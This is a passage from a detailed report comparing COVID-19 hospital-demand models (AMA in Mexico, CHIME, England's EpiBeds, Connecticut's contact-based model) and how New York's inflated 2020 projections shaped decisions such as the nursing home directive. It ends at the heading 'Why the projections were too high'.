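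On 29 April, AMA forecast 1,785 ICU patients for the same area, with cases peaking on 6 May. Palco Quintanarroense reports that López-Gatell later moved the peak to 8 May, citing an update of the 29 April prediction. This matches the 7 May report by Capistrán Ocampo and colleagues. Neither newspaper names the model, but the agreement is too close to be a coincidence, and the June preprint's acknowledgements include López-Gatell.

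Public announcements left out the model's uncertainty ranges. The forecast of 1,785 ICU patients had a range of 879 to 2,835, and the peak could have come at any time from 29 April to 12 May. President Andrés Manuel López Obrador announced that the hardest point would be 6 to 8 May and that the decline would then begin, according to Palco Quintanarroense. Officials also said that Cancún, Villahermosa, Tijuana and the state of Sinaloa were practically at their peaks, according to Quadratín Veracruz. In early April, López-Gatell had expected the peak in June.

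López-Gatell defended the forecast with a comparison for the Valley of Mexico. Palco Quintanarroense reports that the forecast was 11,212 confirmed cases by day 61 of the epidemic, and the actual count was 10,263. The 9% error is weak evidence of accuracy, because a cumulative count consists mostly of cases that had already happened when the forecast was made. Such a count also gives little indication of whether new cases are about to fall.

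Hospitals in the Mexico City area held 4,406 patients on 7 May, and news coverage archived by UNAM, the national university, gives 5,400 for Mexico City and the surrounding state later that month, with 1,197 on ventilators. These numbers are below AMA's median forecasts, and the 4,406 is below even the lowest of its ranges. But occupancy kept rising after the predicted peak. On 18 May Claudia Sheinbaum, the head of Mexico City's government, said the peak would come in late May or early June, according to Vocero (2020). AMA had forecast too many patients and too early a peak, errors that Capistrán and colleagues also report for their model in general.

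### Later reviews of Mexico's response

Sánchez-Talanquer and colleagues sharply criticize the official projections. They write that the government based the length of the national lockdown, which ended on 30 May, on a projection that cases would peak between 6 and 8 May and that 95% of them would have occurred by 25 June. Cases first peaked nationally in mid-July, then stayed at a high level for about three months instead of falling steeply.

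Part of this criticism is unfair to the modellers. The projected peak was for the Mexico City area, and the AMA team had said in every report that the model was not valid nationally. López-Gatell told reporters in June that the combined curve of all 32 states would peak in the first half of July, which was nearly right. The criticism of the government is harder to answer, because the government ended a national lockdown while cases were still rising in much of the country. Mexico News Daily's *Coronavirus predictions, case numbers 'absolutely invalid,' accuse ex-ministers* (2020) quotes one former health minister calling the federal predictions "completely invalid".

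The projections of deaths came from a different source and were much less accurate. Sánchez-Talanquer and colleagues trace them to the outbreak in Hubei, the province around Wuhan, where about 0.2% of people had caught the virus according to official counts. Mexican officials applied that share to their own population, estimated that about 10,000 people would become critically ill, and used that figure to prepare the health system. They later moved to scenarios with 30,000 and 60,000 deaths. By the end of February 2021, Mexico had officially recorded about 185,000 deaths.

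### CHIME's projection for the same city

In *Projected impact of COVID-19 mitigation strategies on hospital services*, Fowler, Moeller and colleagues (2020) applied CHIME, Penn Medicine's hospital calculator, to the same metropolitan area. They entered 1,000 inpatients on 2 April, a first admission on 9 March, an infectious period of ten days, and distancing from 24 March. They assumed that 2.5% of infected people need a hospital bed, for 7 days on average, and 0.75% need intensive care, for 9 days. The area has 29,569 hospital beds.

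| Cut in contact | Peak hospital beds | Peak ICU beds | Peak ventilators | Date of peak in beds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 258,999 | 94,706 | 67,889 | 28 April |
| 50% | 95,448 | 36,493 | 26,899 | 27 May |
| 60% | 60,176 | 23,116 | 17,087 | 16 June |

Even with a 60% cut, CHIME's peak is twice the number of beds and six times AMA's forecast of 29 April, mainly because CHIME assumes a larger share of infected people end up in hospital. About 18.4 million people catch the virus in the CHIME run, and 2.5% of them are admitted, or 460,000 people. AMA's April version also assumes the virus can reach the whole population, but with the preprint's values only about 0.2% of infected people are admitted. CHIME's share is much closer to the 3% seen in Britain's first wave, but its forecast is further from the truth because it has nearly everyone in the city catching the virus, which did not happen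 that spring. AMA's forecast was closer because its implausibly low share of admissions partly offset its implausibly large reachable population.

Fowler and colleagues chose their percentages as illustrations, and none of them brings the epidemic under control. When they ran CHIME again on 7 May with a 60% cut, $R$ was 1.89 and infections doubled every 8.2 days. The actual number of inpatients had grown from about 1,000 to 4,406 in 35 days, doubling every 16 days, which corresponds to an $R$ of about 1.4 in CHIME's formula. The original 60% scenario had reached 4,406 patients ten days before the actual count did. Fowler and colleagues took this as a sign that the peak would come later than projected, but it could equally have meant that the peak would be much lower.

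### A model in which hospitals never fill

AMA assumes that a city can always add more beds. This is the right assumption for forecasting need, because planners want to know how many people will require intensive care even if there is no room for them. Capistrán and colleagues also argue that cities did not run out of beds in practice. According to the health authorities, occupancy in the worst-hit states never went above about 80% in intensive care and 95% on the wards, and nobody reported that an entire city's or state's health system had been overwhelmed.

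A state can have free beds while many of its hospitals are full. Sheinbaum said at one point that 11 public and three private COVID-19 hospitals in the Valley of Mexico were full, according to a press archive at UNAM. Fowler and colleagues write that most of the area's larger hospitals reported being near saturation in May. They add that three quarters of these hospitals were private, and so hard for uninsured people to use, although the government had arranged to use half the beds at 146 private hospitals. A doctor told Sánchez-Talanquer and colleagues about a night when a patient could get a bed only because another had died. They found that official statistics still showed free beds at such times.

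Full hospitals are a serious problem for a model fitted to hospital arrivals. A hospital may never test the people it turns away, which leaves them out of the case counts. Those who die at home may also be missing from the death counts. Both counts then level off as they would at the peak of an epidemic, and the fitted model forecasts falling demand when the shortage is worst. It is unclear how often this happened in Mexico, but the official count certainly missed many deaths. Fowler and colleagues cite an official analysis that found 22,366 more deaths than expected in Mexico City from April to June 2020, an increase of 143%. They also cite work with death certificates that put COVID-19 deaths there at nearly three times the ministry's figure. AMA assumes that 95% of deaths are recorded, which may be reasonable for the hospital deaths it was meant to cover.

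The same problem affects the test of the model's accuracy. The team made forecasts 45 days ahead for the 32 largest cities and counted how often they gave what it calls a sensible upper bound on demand. They did so in 28 cities for hospital beds and 24 for ICU beds, always before occupancy peaked. But occupancy can't exceed the number of beds, so where hospitals were full, a forecast could pass this test and still be lower than the number of people who needed care. The team had deliberately chosen lengths of stay that would make the forecasts too high, reasonably judging a shortage to be worse than a surplus. Even so, demand for intensive care exceeded the bound in eight cities.

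## England and Connecticut: models fitted to hospital counts for health authorities

Modellers in England and Connecticut received hospitals' own daily counts of COVID-19 patients, whereas the AMA team had to work out hospital arrivals from a national case database that ran days behind. In England, a group based mainly at the University of Manchester built EpiBeds, which supplied the NHS with weekly bed forecasts. These forecasts covered the next two weeks and assumed that the virus would keep spreading at its current rate. In Connecticut, Olga Morozova, Zehang Richard Li and Forrest Crawford modelled the state's counties for its public health officials. Their model projected about two months ahead and used phone location data to estimate how often people came close to each other.

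### EpiBeds: sorting patients by what will happen to them

*EpiBeds* (Overton, Pellis and colleagues, 2022) joins an SEIR model of the epidemic to a model of patients' paths through hospital. In the SEIR part, 55% of infected people never have symptoms and are a quarter as infectious as the rest. Of those with symptoms, 8% are admitted to hospital, or 3.6% of everyone infected. These figures come from the literature, but errors in them matter little over two weeks because the model is fitted to the actual number of admissions.

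Most models put all ward patients in one compartment, from which some go home, some move to intensive care and some die. EpiBeds instead divides patients on arrival according to what will happen to them. Doctors couldn't predict this for each patient, but the model needs only the number of patients who follow each path. The division matters because a patient on the way to intensive care leaves the ward after about three days, while one who recovers without it stays for more than nine.

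The table shows the average stay in each of the six hospital compartments and the share of admitted patients who pass through it. The shares follow from the team's estimates for the two waves of 2020.

| Compartment | Days, first wave | Days, second wave | Share, first wave | Share, second wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward, will go home without intensive care | 9.4 | 10.0 | 56% | 64% |
| Ward, will die without intensive care | 8.9 | 12.2 | 32% | 23% |
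| Ward, will enter the ICU | 2.8 | 2.7 | 13% | 13% |
| ICU, will survive | 15.9 | 8.6 | 8% | 9% |
| ICU, will die | 11.8 | 15.3 | 4% | 4% |
| Ward after the ICU | 11.9 | 6.5 | 8% | 9% |

At a steady 100 admissions a day, the first-wave figures imply about 1,120 occupied beds, 180 of them in intensive care, and the second-wave figures imply about 1,150, with 134 in intensive care. A planner using the first-wave figures in the autumn would have been nearly right about the total but a third too high for the ICU. Report 9's assumptions imply 300 occupied ICU beds, because they include 30% of patients needing intensive care. Its assumed ICU stay of ten days was shorter than the first-wave average of about 14.5 days in these records, although Ferguson later said that ten days had been too long.

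EpiBeds uses a constant exit rate for hospital stays because, for most types of stay in the English records, the standard deviation of the length was close to the average, as a constant rate would produce. AMA splits hospital stays into chains of short steps. EpiBeds uses such chains only outside the hospital, for the incubation period and the days between first symptoms and admission.

### Lengths of stay from a partly complete list

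The lengths of stay come from a national list of patients that gives the dates each one entered hospital, moved to intensive care, went home or died. Hospitals chose which patients to report, and some reported only those in critical care, so the list couldn't show how many patients there were or what share needed intensive care, though it could show how long patients on a particular path through the hospital stayed.

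The team had to correct for the short stays that dominate early data. It used only completed stays, and gave a stay of $x$ days that began on day $e$ the likelihood

$$\frac{f(x)}{F(T-e)}$$

where $f(x)$ is the probability that a stay lasts $x$ days, $T$ is the last day of data, and $F(T-e)$ is the probability that the stay ends by then. If only 40% of ICU stays end within ten days, a completed stay that began ten days ago comes from a group in which 60% of patients are still in their beds, and dividing by 0.4 allows for them.

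This wasn't enough in the first weeks, because the formula has very little information about long stays when nobody has yet stayed longer than a month. In the earlier preprint by Overton, Pellis and colleagues (2021), the estimated average ICU stay for patients who survived intensive care was 5.6 days using data up to the end of March, 11.3 up to the end of April and 16.5 up to the end of May.

With the lengths of stay fixed, the team fitted the model to four daily series: admissions, all occupied beds, occupied ICU beds and deaths in hospital. They used Bayesian fitting to estimate the contact rate in each period and the share of patients on each path. The death counts didn't record whether a patient had been in intensive care, so different combinations of ward and ICU deaths could fit them about equally well. To choose between these combinations, the team used the patient list, which covered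 about 90% of ICU patients and showed a first-wave death rate of 36% among them.

Overton and colleagues attribute the fall in deaths outside intensive care, from 32% of admissions to 23%, to younger patients and possibly better treatment. Some of the fall may come from a change in how they counted admissions. For the first wave they counted only patients who tested positive after admission, because including those who had tested positive beforehand made the four series inconsistent. For the second wave they counted both groups. Counting fewer admissions in the first wave would make the share who died look larger.

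### A contact rate that changes in steps

In EpiBeds, the contact rate $\beta$ stays constant until a set date and then jumps to a new value. The team chose these dates by hand, using policy changes and visible bends in the hospital data. Their parameters give an average infectious period of about 3.1 days, with people who never have symptoms given a quarter of the weight. The first lockdown cut $R$ from 3.0 to 0.67, so $\beta$ fell from almost 1 a day to about 0.22.

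| Starting date in 2020 | $R$ | Reason for the step |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March | 3.0 | Slower growth before the lockdown |
| 24 March | 0.67 | First lockdown |
| 11 April | 0.81 | Slower decline |
| 15 August | 1.6 | Rising admissions |
| 6 September | 1.5 | Change in trend |
| 14 October | 1.2 | Strict local rules in Merseyside |
| 5 November | 0.80 | Second lockdown |
| 18 November | 1.15 | Alpha variant and possibly more mixing |
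| 10 December | 1.4 | Standard step three weeks before the end of the data |

More steps would have fitted the past better, but the model would then have followed random noise. The last step normally falls three weeks before the data end, so the latest contact rate is an average over those three weeks. The forecast carries that rate forward for 14 days. It leaves out the effect of any policy introduced in the last week of data, because that effect doesn't yet appear in the hospital counts. When the team knew that rules had changed or were about to change, it often also sent scenario projections that fixed $R$ at a range of values from the date of the change.

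### EpiBeds against later hospital counts

To test the model, the team made two-week forecasts for the 1st and 15th of each month. The 90% prediction intervals contained 80% of the later counts of occupied beds, 73% for ICU beds, 76% for admissions and 80% for deaths. Overton and colleagues call this reasonably good, but the counts fell outside the intervals 20% to 27% of the time, rather than the expected 10%. The intervals are too narrow because the model treats its lengths of stay as exactly known.

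The team had changed the live model continually, so it produced these forecasts afterwards with the finished version, using the data available on each date. They may be better than the forecasts the NHS received at the time.

On 1 April the forecast interval was so wide that it included both a growing and a shrinking epidemic. On 15 April, after admissions had peaked, the forecast was too high because it probably overestimated transmission. It used lengths of stay from the end of March, when the estimated ICU stay was about a third of its eventual value, and shorter stays mean that more admissions are needed to fill the same number of beds. In September and October, patients were older than before. Fewer of them went to intensive care and more died, so the forecasts were too high for ICU beds and too low for deaths.

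The forecast of 1 December missed the trend completely because it assumed that the decline under the second lockdown would continue, when transmission had started to rise again around 18 November. The team drops the last two days of admissions because they are incomplete, and people typically reach hospital nine days after infection. The newest usable admissions therefore mostly reflected infections up to about 19 November. Almost none of the rise was visible in the hospital data, so no choice of steps could have detected it.

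### How the forecasts reached the NHS

EpiBeds covered England, its regions, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Its weekly results went first to SAGE's modelling group, SPI-M-O (also known as SPI-M). On 23 March, SPI-M set up a system to combine forecasts from six institutions, according to Funk, Abbott and colleagues in *Short-term forecasts to inform the response to the Covid-19 epidemic*. Teams made forecasts for each day up to three weeks ahead, submitting them three times a week at first and once a week from late May.

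SPI-M's *Short-term forecasts* (2020), a pilot dated 7 April, lists five models. One is an SEIR model from Manchester and Oxford, then fitted only to new hospital cases. Funk and colleagues later list a model with the same structure as EpiBeds, fitted to all four hospital series. According to SPI-M's *Short-term Forecasts* (2020) of 2 June, SPI-M left some forecasts out of its slides for SAGE because the numbers were low or the model fitted past data poorly.

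There are two simple ways to combine forecasts, and they treat disagreement very differently. Suppose one model gives a 90% interval of 380 to 420 beds and another gives 580 to 620. Averaging the ends of the intervals gives 480 to 520, a range that neither model considers likely. The alternative is to mix the two probability distributions:

$$p(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, p_k(y)$$

Here $p_k(y)$ is the probability that model $k$ gives to $y$ beds, and the weights $w_k$ add up to 1. With equal weights, the 90% interval runs from about 385 to 615, so a planner can see that the models disagree.

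Bowman, Silk and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty quantification for epidemiological forecasts of COVID-19 through combinations of model predictions*, tried both approaches on forecasts from May for the four nations and seven English regions. They also tested weights based on each model's past performance. These caused problems when a team changed its model, because the weights still reflected the old version. In the North West in mid-May, a jump in the most heavily weighted model's forecast distorted the combined forecast of occupied beds.

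With its forecasts of 17 May, SPI-M-O warned in *COVID-19 short-term forecasts* (2020) that the models follow past trends and can't predict the effect of new distancing rules until it shows in the data. In late August, SPI-M-O replaced these forecasts with weekly projections four to six weeks ahead, according to Manley, Bayley and colleagues (2024), in *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions*. Because they assumed that nothing would change except immunity, these were scenario projections, although a reader could easily take them for forecasts. SPI-M-O published only the combined result, but policymakers could see the separate models and discussed them at weekly meetings. Since the NHS planned with the combined figures, it is hard to trace any decision about beds to EpiBeds alone.

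### Connecticut's counties and hospitals

*One year of modeling and forecasting COVID-19 transmission to support policymakers* (Morozova, Li and Crawford, 2021) describes an SEIR model for each Connecticut county. In the model, nearly all contact takes place within a county, and 1.5% is with people from neighbouring counties. The infection rate has much the same form as in the Johns Hopkins pipeline, but uses these fixed shares instead of travel figures for each pair of counties. People without symptoms count as less infectious.

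The model divides infections into asymptomatic, mild and severe, and every severe case needs a hospital bed. Patients turned away because a county's hospitals are full have a higher risk of death, whereas AMA assumes there is always room. The model has only one hospital compartment, so unlike EpiBeds it can't forecast demand for ICU beds.

The team fitted the model to hospital occupancy, cumulative hospitalizations and hospital deaths. The Connecticut Hospital Association supplied most of the data, along with the number of available beds and the average length of stay each month. The Department of Public Health supplied hospital deaths broken down by where the patient had lived. By the end of October 2020, residents of nursing homes, prisons and similar institutions accounted for about 73% of the state's COVID-19 deaths, and an outbreak in a nursing home is a poor guide to how fast the virus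 spreads outside it. The team therefore estimated how many hospital patients came from institutions, fitted the model to the others, and added the institutional patients back to get total bed demand.

### Contact measured from mobile devices

The contact rate in the Connecticut model is

$$\beta(t) = \beta_0\, M(t)\, e^{B(t)}$$

$\beta_0$ is the value of $\beta$ before the epidemic, and $M(t)$ is the amount of close contact on day $t$ relative to February and early March 2020. $B(t)$ is a correction that the team estimates from the hospital data and that can change direction every two weeks. If contact is at 40% of normal and the correction raises transmission by 10%, $\beta$ is 44% of its starting value.

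Crawford, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of close interpersonal contact on COVID-19 incidence*, explain how they measured $M(t)$. They bought location records from X-Mode, a company that collects them through phone apps, under a contract with the health department. The calculation has four steps:

1. Find pairs of devices that are standing still near each other at the same time.
2. Replace each reported position with a bell-shaped cloud of possible positions, whose width depends on the location error that the device reports.
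3. Calculate the probability that the two devices are within six feet of each other.
4. Add up these probabilities for each device and day, and assign the total to the town where the device spends most of its time.

If two phones report the same position, and each has a typical error of 5 metres in every direction, the probability that they are within six feet of each other is only about 3%. If they report positions 10 metres apart, the probability is about 1%. The measure cannot be used to establish that two particular people met, but 30 encounters in which both phones report the same position add up to about one expected contact.

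On an average day the sample contained 141,617 devices, or about one for every 25 residents. If the sample were random, it would include both people in only about one of every 600 encounters. The total number of contacts recorded is therefore meaningless by itself, and the model uses only the change since February.

Mobility data usually measure how far people travel or how long they are away from home, rather than close contact. Even measures based on the distance between devices often use large distances, such as 50 metres. By early July, most mobility measures in Connecticut had returned to near their February and March levels, but close contact was still low and rose only slowly over the summer. Crawford and colleagues suggest that people had gone back to work and to the shops but were keeping their distance from each other.

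The difference has a large effect on a forecast. Morozova and colleagues estimated $R_0$ at 4.7, so a model that took its contact rate directly from mobility data would have put $R$ above 4 in July, if nothing else had changed. The hospital data implied a value slightly above 1. Crawford and colleagues also ran the model with data from Google, Apple, Facebook and the mapping company Descartes Labs, and it fitted worse with each of the four than with the contact measure. The correction $B(t)$ can make up for a poor measure when the model is fitted to past data, so the stronger evidence for the contact measure is that $B(t)$ stayed close to zero when the model used it.

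A CHIME user has to enter a percentage for the reduction in contact, while the Connecticut team could measure the reduction up to the present. For the future, the team also had to assume a value, and either kept the latest value or tried several.

The measure also excludes contact between people who live together, although Report 9 put about a third of transmission in the home. It misses people on moving buses and trains, and residents who work in New York. It can count two people on different floors of the same building as a contact, and it doesn't account for masks. Coverage was slightly lower in towns with more poverty and more non-white residents.

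### What Connecticut's officials asked

In spring 2020, officials wanted to know how soon they could lift school closures and the stay-at-home order, how to avoid a resurgence, and how each phase of reopening would affect cases, hospitalizations and deaths. Around the time Governor Ned Lamont published his reopening plans in early May, the team made projections through August for several possible increases in contact. During the summer, the main question was whether to reopen schools and universities. At the end of August, the team projected a statewide resurgence in the autumn under various assumptions about how much reopening would increase contact.

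The projected resurgence came, but the state reopened further despite the projection. On 17 September the health department reported that weekly cases over the previous four weeks had been 62% above their July and early August average. Lamont still raised capacity limits for restaurants and other indoor businesses from 8 October. The team later estimated that $R$ reached its autumn maximum of 1.45 about a week after that. Lamont reversed part of the reopening on 6 November. Morozova and colleagues write that officials find it hard to act on predictions alone, and that models help most when they agree with other evidence, such as wastewater tests and emergency department visits.

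The team also estimated quantities that officials couldn't observe. An estimated 5.2% of residents outside institutions had caught the virus by the beginning of June 2020 (95% interval 3.6% to 6.8%), compared with 4.0% in an antibody survey in June and July. By 1 March 2021 the estimate was 21%, and testing had detected about 36% of those infections. Over the whole period, an estimated 4.1% of infected people went to hospital. Excluding residents of institutions, the figure was 3.4%, close to the 3.6% assumed in EpiBeds. The estimate of $R_0$ is weaker because it depends on how many people had the virus at the start, which can't be determined from the early growth in cases.

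### Too many patients in the summer projections

The first version of the model, used for the May projections, treated the school closure and the lockdown as fixed cuts in contact and did not separate institutions from the rest of the state. It stopped fitting the data as more accumulated, so the team let the contact rate, the share of severe infections, the length of stay and the hospital death rate change over time.

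The team tested this version by fitting it to data up to each of five dates and projecting two months ahead with the latest values held constant. The projections from 20 May and 17 June still overestimated the number of hospital patients over the summer, mainly because the share of infections that were severe fell sharply after the first wave and patients went home sooner. Because these two effects multiply, if the severe share falls by a third and the average stay by a quarter, the same number of infections fills half as many beds. Later projections were more accurate, and their intervals were generally narrower when the epidemic was clearly shrinking.

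Morozova and colleagues conclude that when such changes are likely, several scenarios represent the uncertainty better than one projection. They also advise against treating policy dates as the dates when behaviour changes. Close contact in Connecticut fell about a week before the stay-at-home order took effect on 23 March, and began to rise before the state lifted the order. They distrust case counts because a change in who gets tested can alter the share of infections detected, even when the number of tests stays the same.

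### What direct access made possible

Access to hospital data let both teams find problems that outsiders would probably have missed. In England, two data series that should have added up to total admissions gave a worse fit when combined. In Connecticut, the published hospital totals did not show that many patients came from nursing homes. A national model that used only public figures would have treated the nursing home outbreaks as ordinary spread.

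The English team had records of individual patients, so it could model each path through hospital and forecast ICU beds. The Connecticut team had monthly averages for length of stay, but it also had a health department that would pay for phone data and ask it specific questions. It could therefore make projections for particular decisions, such as reopening schools. The English team used EpiBeds to answer much the same question every week, which suited the NHS and made the results easy to combine with those of other groups.

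Neither kind of access let the teams foresee changes in patients' ages. Connecticut's beds emptied faster than projected in the summer because patients were younger, and the English ICU forecasts became less accurate in the autumn because patients were older. The Connecticut team could adjust for such changes as they happened, using the share of confirmed cases aged 60 or over. EpiBeds has no age groups, partly because the NHS reports did not give ages for every series when its team built it.

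The phone data also showed changes in contact at once, while hospital admissions took more than a week to respond. With a similar measure, the EpiBeds team might have noticed any increase in mixing in late November 2020 before making its forecast of 1 December. The measure would not have detected the Alpha variant, which spread more easily at the same level of contact.

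## New York in spring 2020: projections and decisions

New York State, like Connecticut, had daily patient counts from its hospitals in spring 2020, but it used projections from outside groups to plan for the peak. Governor Andrew Cuomo told New Yorkers that COVID-19 patients might need 110,000 or even 140,000 hospital beds. At the peak, on 12 April, COVID-19 patients filled 18,825 beds. By then the state had expanded its hospitals, built temporary ones and asked for tens of thousands of ventilators. It had also told nursing homes to take in infected patients, a decision that critics blame on the inflated projections.

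### The figures and where they came from

Cuomo gave his first figures on 17 March, when New York's hospitals had 264 patients with confirmed infections. He put the state's capacity at 53,000 hospital beds and 3,000 ICU beds, according to Rev's *Andrew Cuomo New York Coronavirus Briefing Transcript* (2020). The table compares his main projections with the peak that the New York State Department of Health (2020) reported to legislators in August.

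| Date of statement | Hospital beds | Intensive care | Date of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March | 55,000–110,000 | 18,000–37,000 ICU beds | About 1 May |
| 24 March | Up to 140,000 | Up to 40,000 ICU beds | Mid-April |
| 1 April, if distancing has little effect | 110,000 | 37,000 ventilators | End of April |
| 1 April, if most people comply | 75,000 | 25,000 ventilators | End of April |
| *Recorded peak* | 18,825 | 5,225 ICU patients, 4,449 of them on ventilators | 12 April |

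Cuomo announced the figure of 140,000 in a briefing that CNN (2020) broadcast. He said one forecaster had first compared the epidemic to a freight train and now compared it to a bullet train. The new figure was plausible at the time. An Associated Press report on Medical Xpress (2020) put the number of hospital patients at 3,800 on 25 March, with cases likely to rise for perhaps three more weeks. The number of patients had been doubling about every two days, and doubling every four days would have been enough to reach 140,000 in three weeks.

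Growth in New York's COVID-19 hospitalizations was already slowing in late March. According to VICE's *New York Is Still Scrambling to Find Enough Hospitals Beds*, the doubling time rose from 2 days to 4.7 between 22 and 24 March. Cuomo called this "almost too good to be true" and said he had little confidence in any one projection. Hospitals had about 12,000 COVID-19 patients on 1 April and 16,000 on 6 April, which means a doubling time of about 12 days.

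The consulting firm McKinsey combined other groups' models into a single one for the state, as Cuomo explains in Rev's *Andrew Cuomo New York Coronavirus Briefing Transcript April 1* (2020). In Rev's *Andrew Cuomo New York COVID-19 Briefing Transcript April 10* (2020), he attributes a projection of 136,000 beds to Columbia University, 110,000 and 55,000 to two McKinsey scenarios, and 73,000 to IHME. Columbia's figure was for New York City alone, which had at most 36,000 beds. Cuomo's figure of 140,000 for the whole state may have come from Columbia's, but the only evidence is that the numbers are similar. Shaman, who led the Columbia group, told Newsday that the models "aren't forecasts, they're projections".

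Nathaniel Hupert of Weill Cornell Medicine had also told state officials before mid-March to expect a peak of 13,800 to 61,000 patients, according to ProPublica's *How America's Hospitals Survived the First Wave of the Coronavirus*. The actual peak fell within that range, near the bottom, while the lowest figure Cuomo gave the public, 55,000, was near the top. But Hupert's range was so wide that a cautious planner might have made many of the same preparations.

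### Decisions that followed the projections

The best-documented link between a projection and a decision is the order of 23 March that every hospital increase its capacity by at least 50%. Governor Andrew Cuomo said that day that the state had 53,000 beds and would need 110,000. He asked hospitals to aim for a 100% increase because that "solves the mathematical projection" (Rev, *Governor Andrew Cuomo Coronavirus Briefing Transcript March 23*, 2020). The Health Department later overstated the order, telling legislators that it had required hospitals to double their beds. By 10 April, Cuomo said, the hospitals could hold 90,000 patients.

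The temporary hospitals had a similar justification. On 26 March, according to Rev (2020), Cuomo was aiming for 140,000 beds across hospitals and overflow sites, and officials were considering dormitories and hotels. The Health Department's testimony also cites the projection of 140,000 as the reason for the new sites. The largest, in the Javits Center, a Manhattan convention centre, treated 1,095 patients. The USNS Comfort, a Navy hospital ship, treated 182. Three more sites, with a total of 2,162 beds, never opened.

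The state also cancelled non-urgent operations from 25 March, which would free 25% to 35% of hospital beds, according to Hudson Valley Post's *All New York Hospital Must Increase Capacity by 50 Percent*. The projections were probably less important to this decision, since Northwell Health, a chain of 17 hospitals, had cancelled its own non-urgent operations on 16 March, the day before Cuomo announced his first figures.

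Cuomo justified his request for 30,000 ventilators with the same projections. At a briefing on 28 March, he said the state was planning for the "worst case scenario" in the models (Rev, 2020). New York's hospitals had about 4,000 ventilators, and the state had bought 7,000 more. At the peak, 4,449 COVID-19 patients needed a ventilator, so the original 4,000 would not have been enough for them alone. The state met the need by sending hospitals about 2,600 more, less than a tenth of the number it had requested.

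At the peak, New York had 5,225 ICU patients, but it had started with only 3,000 ICU beds. All COVID-19 patients together would have filled only 36% of the state's ordinary hospital beds. The projections overstated the need for ICU beds by at least a factor of three, but they were right that the state didn't have enough. Ignoring them completely would have left patients without intensive care.

Hospitals were still under severe strain. On 6 April, with 16,000 COVID-19 patients in the state, Cuomo said in Rev's *Gov Andrew Cuomo New York COVID-19 Briefing Transcript April 6* (2020) that the system was "at red line" and that staff couldn't work any harder. Some hospitals were overwhelmed while others had room. Elmhurst Hospital in Queens was one of the first to be overwhelmed, in the third week of March, when the state had no system for sharing patients between hospitals. The state set up a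 coordination centre on 30 March, which helped move nearly 1,450 patients. A statewide projection of beds gave little warning of the strain on staff or the uneven load, since it didn't show who would look after patients or where they would arrive.

Cuomo also used the projections to argue for restrictions. On 17 March he said that hospitals couldn't cope with the expected number of patients, so the state had to slow the spread. Whether lower projections would have delayed the stay-at-home order of 22 March can only be inferred. Even his lowest figure, 55,000, was more than the total number of beds in the state.

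### IHME's ICU forecasts for New York

*A Case Study in Model Failure* (Chin, Samia and colleagues, 2020) compared IHME's forecasts of ICU occupancy in New York with the actual numbers. Each forecast issued from 25 to 31 March gave a 95% prediction interval for 1 April. These intervals were 5,000 to 15,000 beds wide, but all of them were entirely above the actual number. Governor Cuomo reported about 3,000 ICU patients on 1 April.

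IHME's forecast of 31 March was off by thousands of beds just one day ahead. The state announced the number of ICU patients every day, but IHME was still estimating current occupancy from forecast deaths. The forecasts shared most of their assumptions, so their errors were not independent. But comparing the first forecast with that day's count would have revealed the problem immediately. Chin and colleagues recommend this kind of check, with the measures of accuracy chosen in advance.

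From the third week of April, the model instead predicted too few ICU patients. In late April it predicted that there would be none by mid-May, probably because its death curve fell almost as steeply as it had risen. New York still had 120 ICU patients on 12 August. A hospital that had followed the forecasts would have prepared far too many ICU beds in March and closed them too soon in May.

### The nursing home directive

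On 25 March the Health Department told nursing homes to admit COVID-19 patients discharged from hospitals. Chin and colleagues call the directive a major mistake and say the state issued it because it expected hospitals to run out of beds. They cite an Associated Press count of more than 4,500 patients sent to nursing homes under the directive, and more than 5,800 deaths in the homes.

There is good evidence that the state wanted to free hospital beds, although most of it comes from later statements. A witness told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that this was the directive's purpose, and that a hospital association said it had proposed the idea to the governor's office. Nursing home groups said nobody had consulted them. Two of these groups had already described the directive as part of the effort to expand hospital capacity, in a statement quoted by RiverheadLOCAL (2020). The IHME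 forecasts that Chin and colleagues tested are very unlikely to have prompted the directive, because IHME released the first of them at about the same time. If projections did prompt it, they were the earlier projections of 110,000 and 140,000 beds.

The number of deaths the directive caused is harder to establish. In July 2020, the New York State Department of Health defended the directive in *Factors Associated with Nursing Home Infections and Fatalities in New York State* (2020). According to WKBW's *COVID-19 in nursing homes*, the department counted 6,326 such admissions by 8 May and concluded that they "could not be the driver" of infections or deaths. It blamed staff who had caught the virus by mid-March without knowing it. In later testimony, the department pointed out that deaths in nursing homes peaked on 8 April, six days before admissions did. In slides for legislators (New York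 State Department of Health, 2020), it added that 304 of the 310 homes that admitted these patients already had the virus.

This is fairly convincing evidence that the transfers did not start most of the outbreaks. The transfers could still have done harm, since new patients can make an existing outbreak worse.

*Documents Showed Evidence of Harm from Nursing Home Order*, from the Empire Center, a think tank critical of Cuomo, reports figures that the state compiled in June 2020 but that became public only in 2024. In homes that had admitted or readmitted infected patients, 8.1% of residents died of COVID-19, compared with 4.1% in homes that had not. The gap was smaller within New York City, at 6.8% and 4.3%, so location probably explains part of the statewide difference. The comparison also counts residents who returned after treatment. A home with a bad outbreak sends more residents to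 hospital and takes more of them back, so the outbreak can cause the readmissions. The order probably caused some deaths, but these figures can't show how many.

Later reviews have reached opposite conclusions about the state's nursing home policy. The Olson Group, a consulting firm hired by the state, wrote in 2024 that the policy was an attempt to preserve hospital capacity and avoid discrimination against patients. Empire Report New York's *Re-Examining the Cuomo Administration's Nursing Home Policies During Covid-19* (2024) quotes the Olson Group's finding that outcomes in New York's nursing homes were "not substantially inconsistent" with those nationwide. The Republican majority on a House subcommittee accused Cuomo's administration of recklessly exposing vulnerable people. According to the House Oversight Committee's *New COVID Select Memo Exposes Former New York Governor Andrew Cuomo*,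 the directive left out federal guidance on infection control and didn't consider whether a home could look after infected patients. Cuomo has consistently defended his actions, according to The Hill's *COVID subcommittee accuses Cuomo of 'wrongdoing' in investigation report*.

The projections can explain why the state issued the directive, but not why the state kept it so long. On 10 April, Cuomo told reporters that the actual curve was far below all the projections and that hospitals could hold 90,000 patients. Admissions to nursing homes peaked four days later, and the directive stayed in force until 10 May. Empire Center's *Hochul's Pandemic Study Is a $4.3 Million Flop* makes a similar point, and adds that the Javits Center went largely unused. The state couldn't have sent these patients there when it issued the directive on 25 March, because federal officials at first reserved the site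 for patients without COVID-19, but it could from 3 April.

### Why the projections were too high

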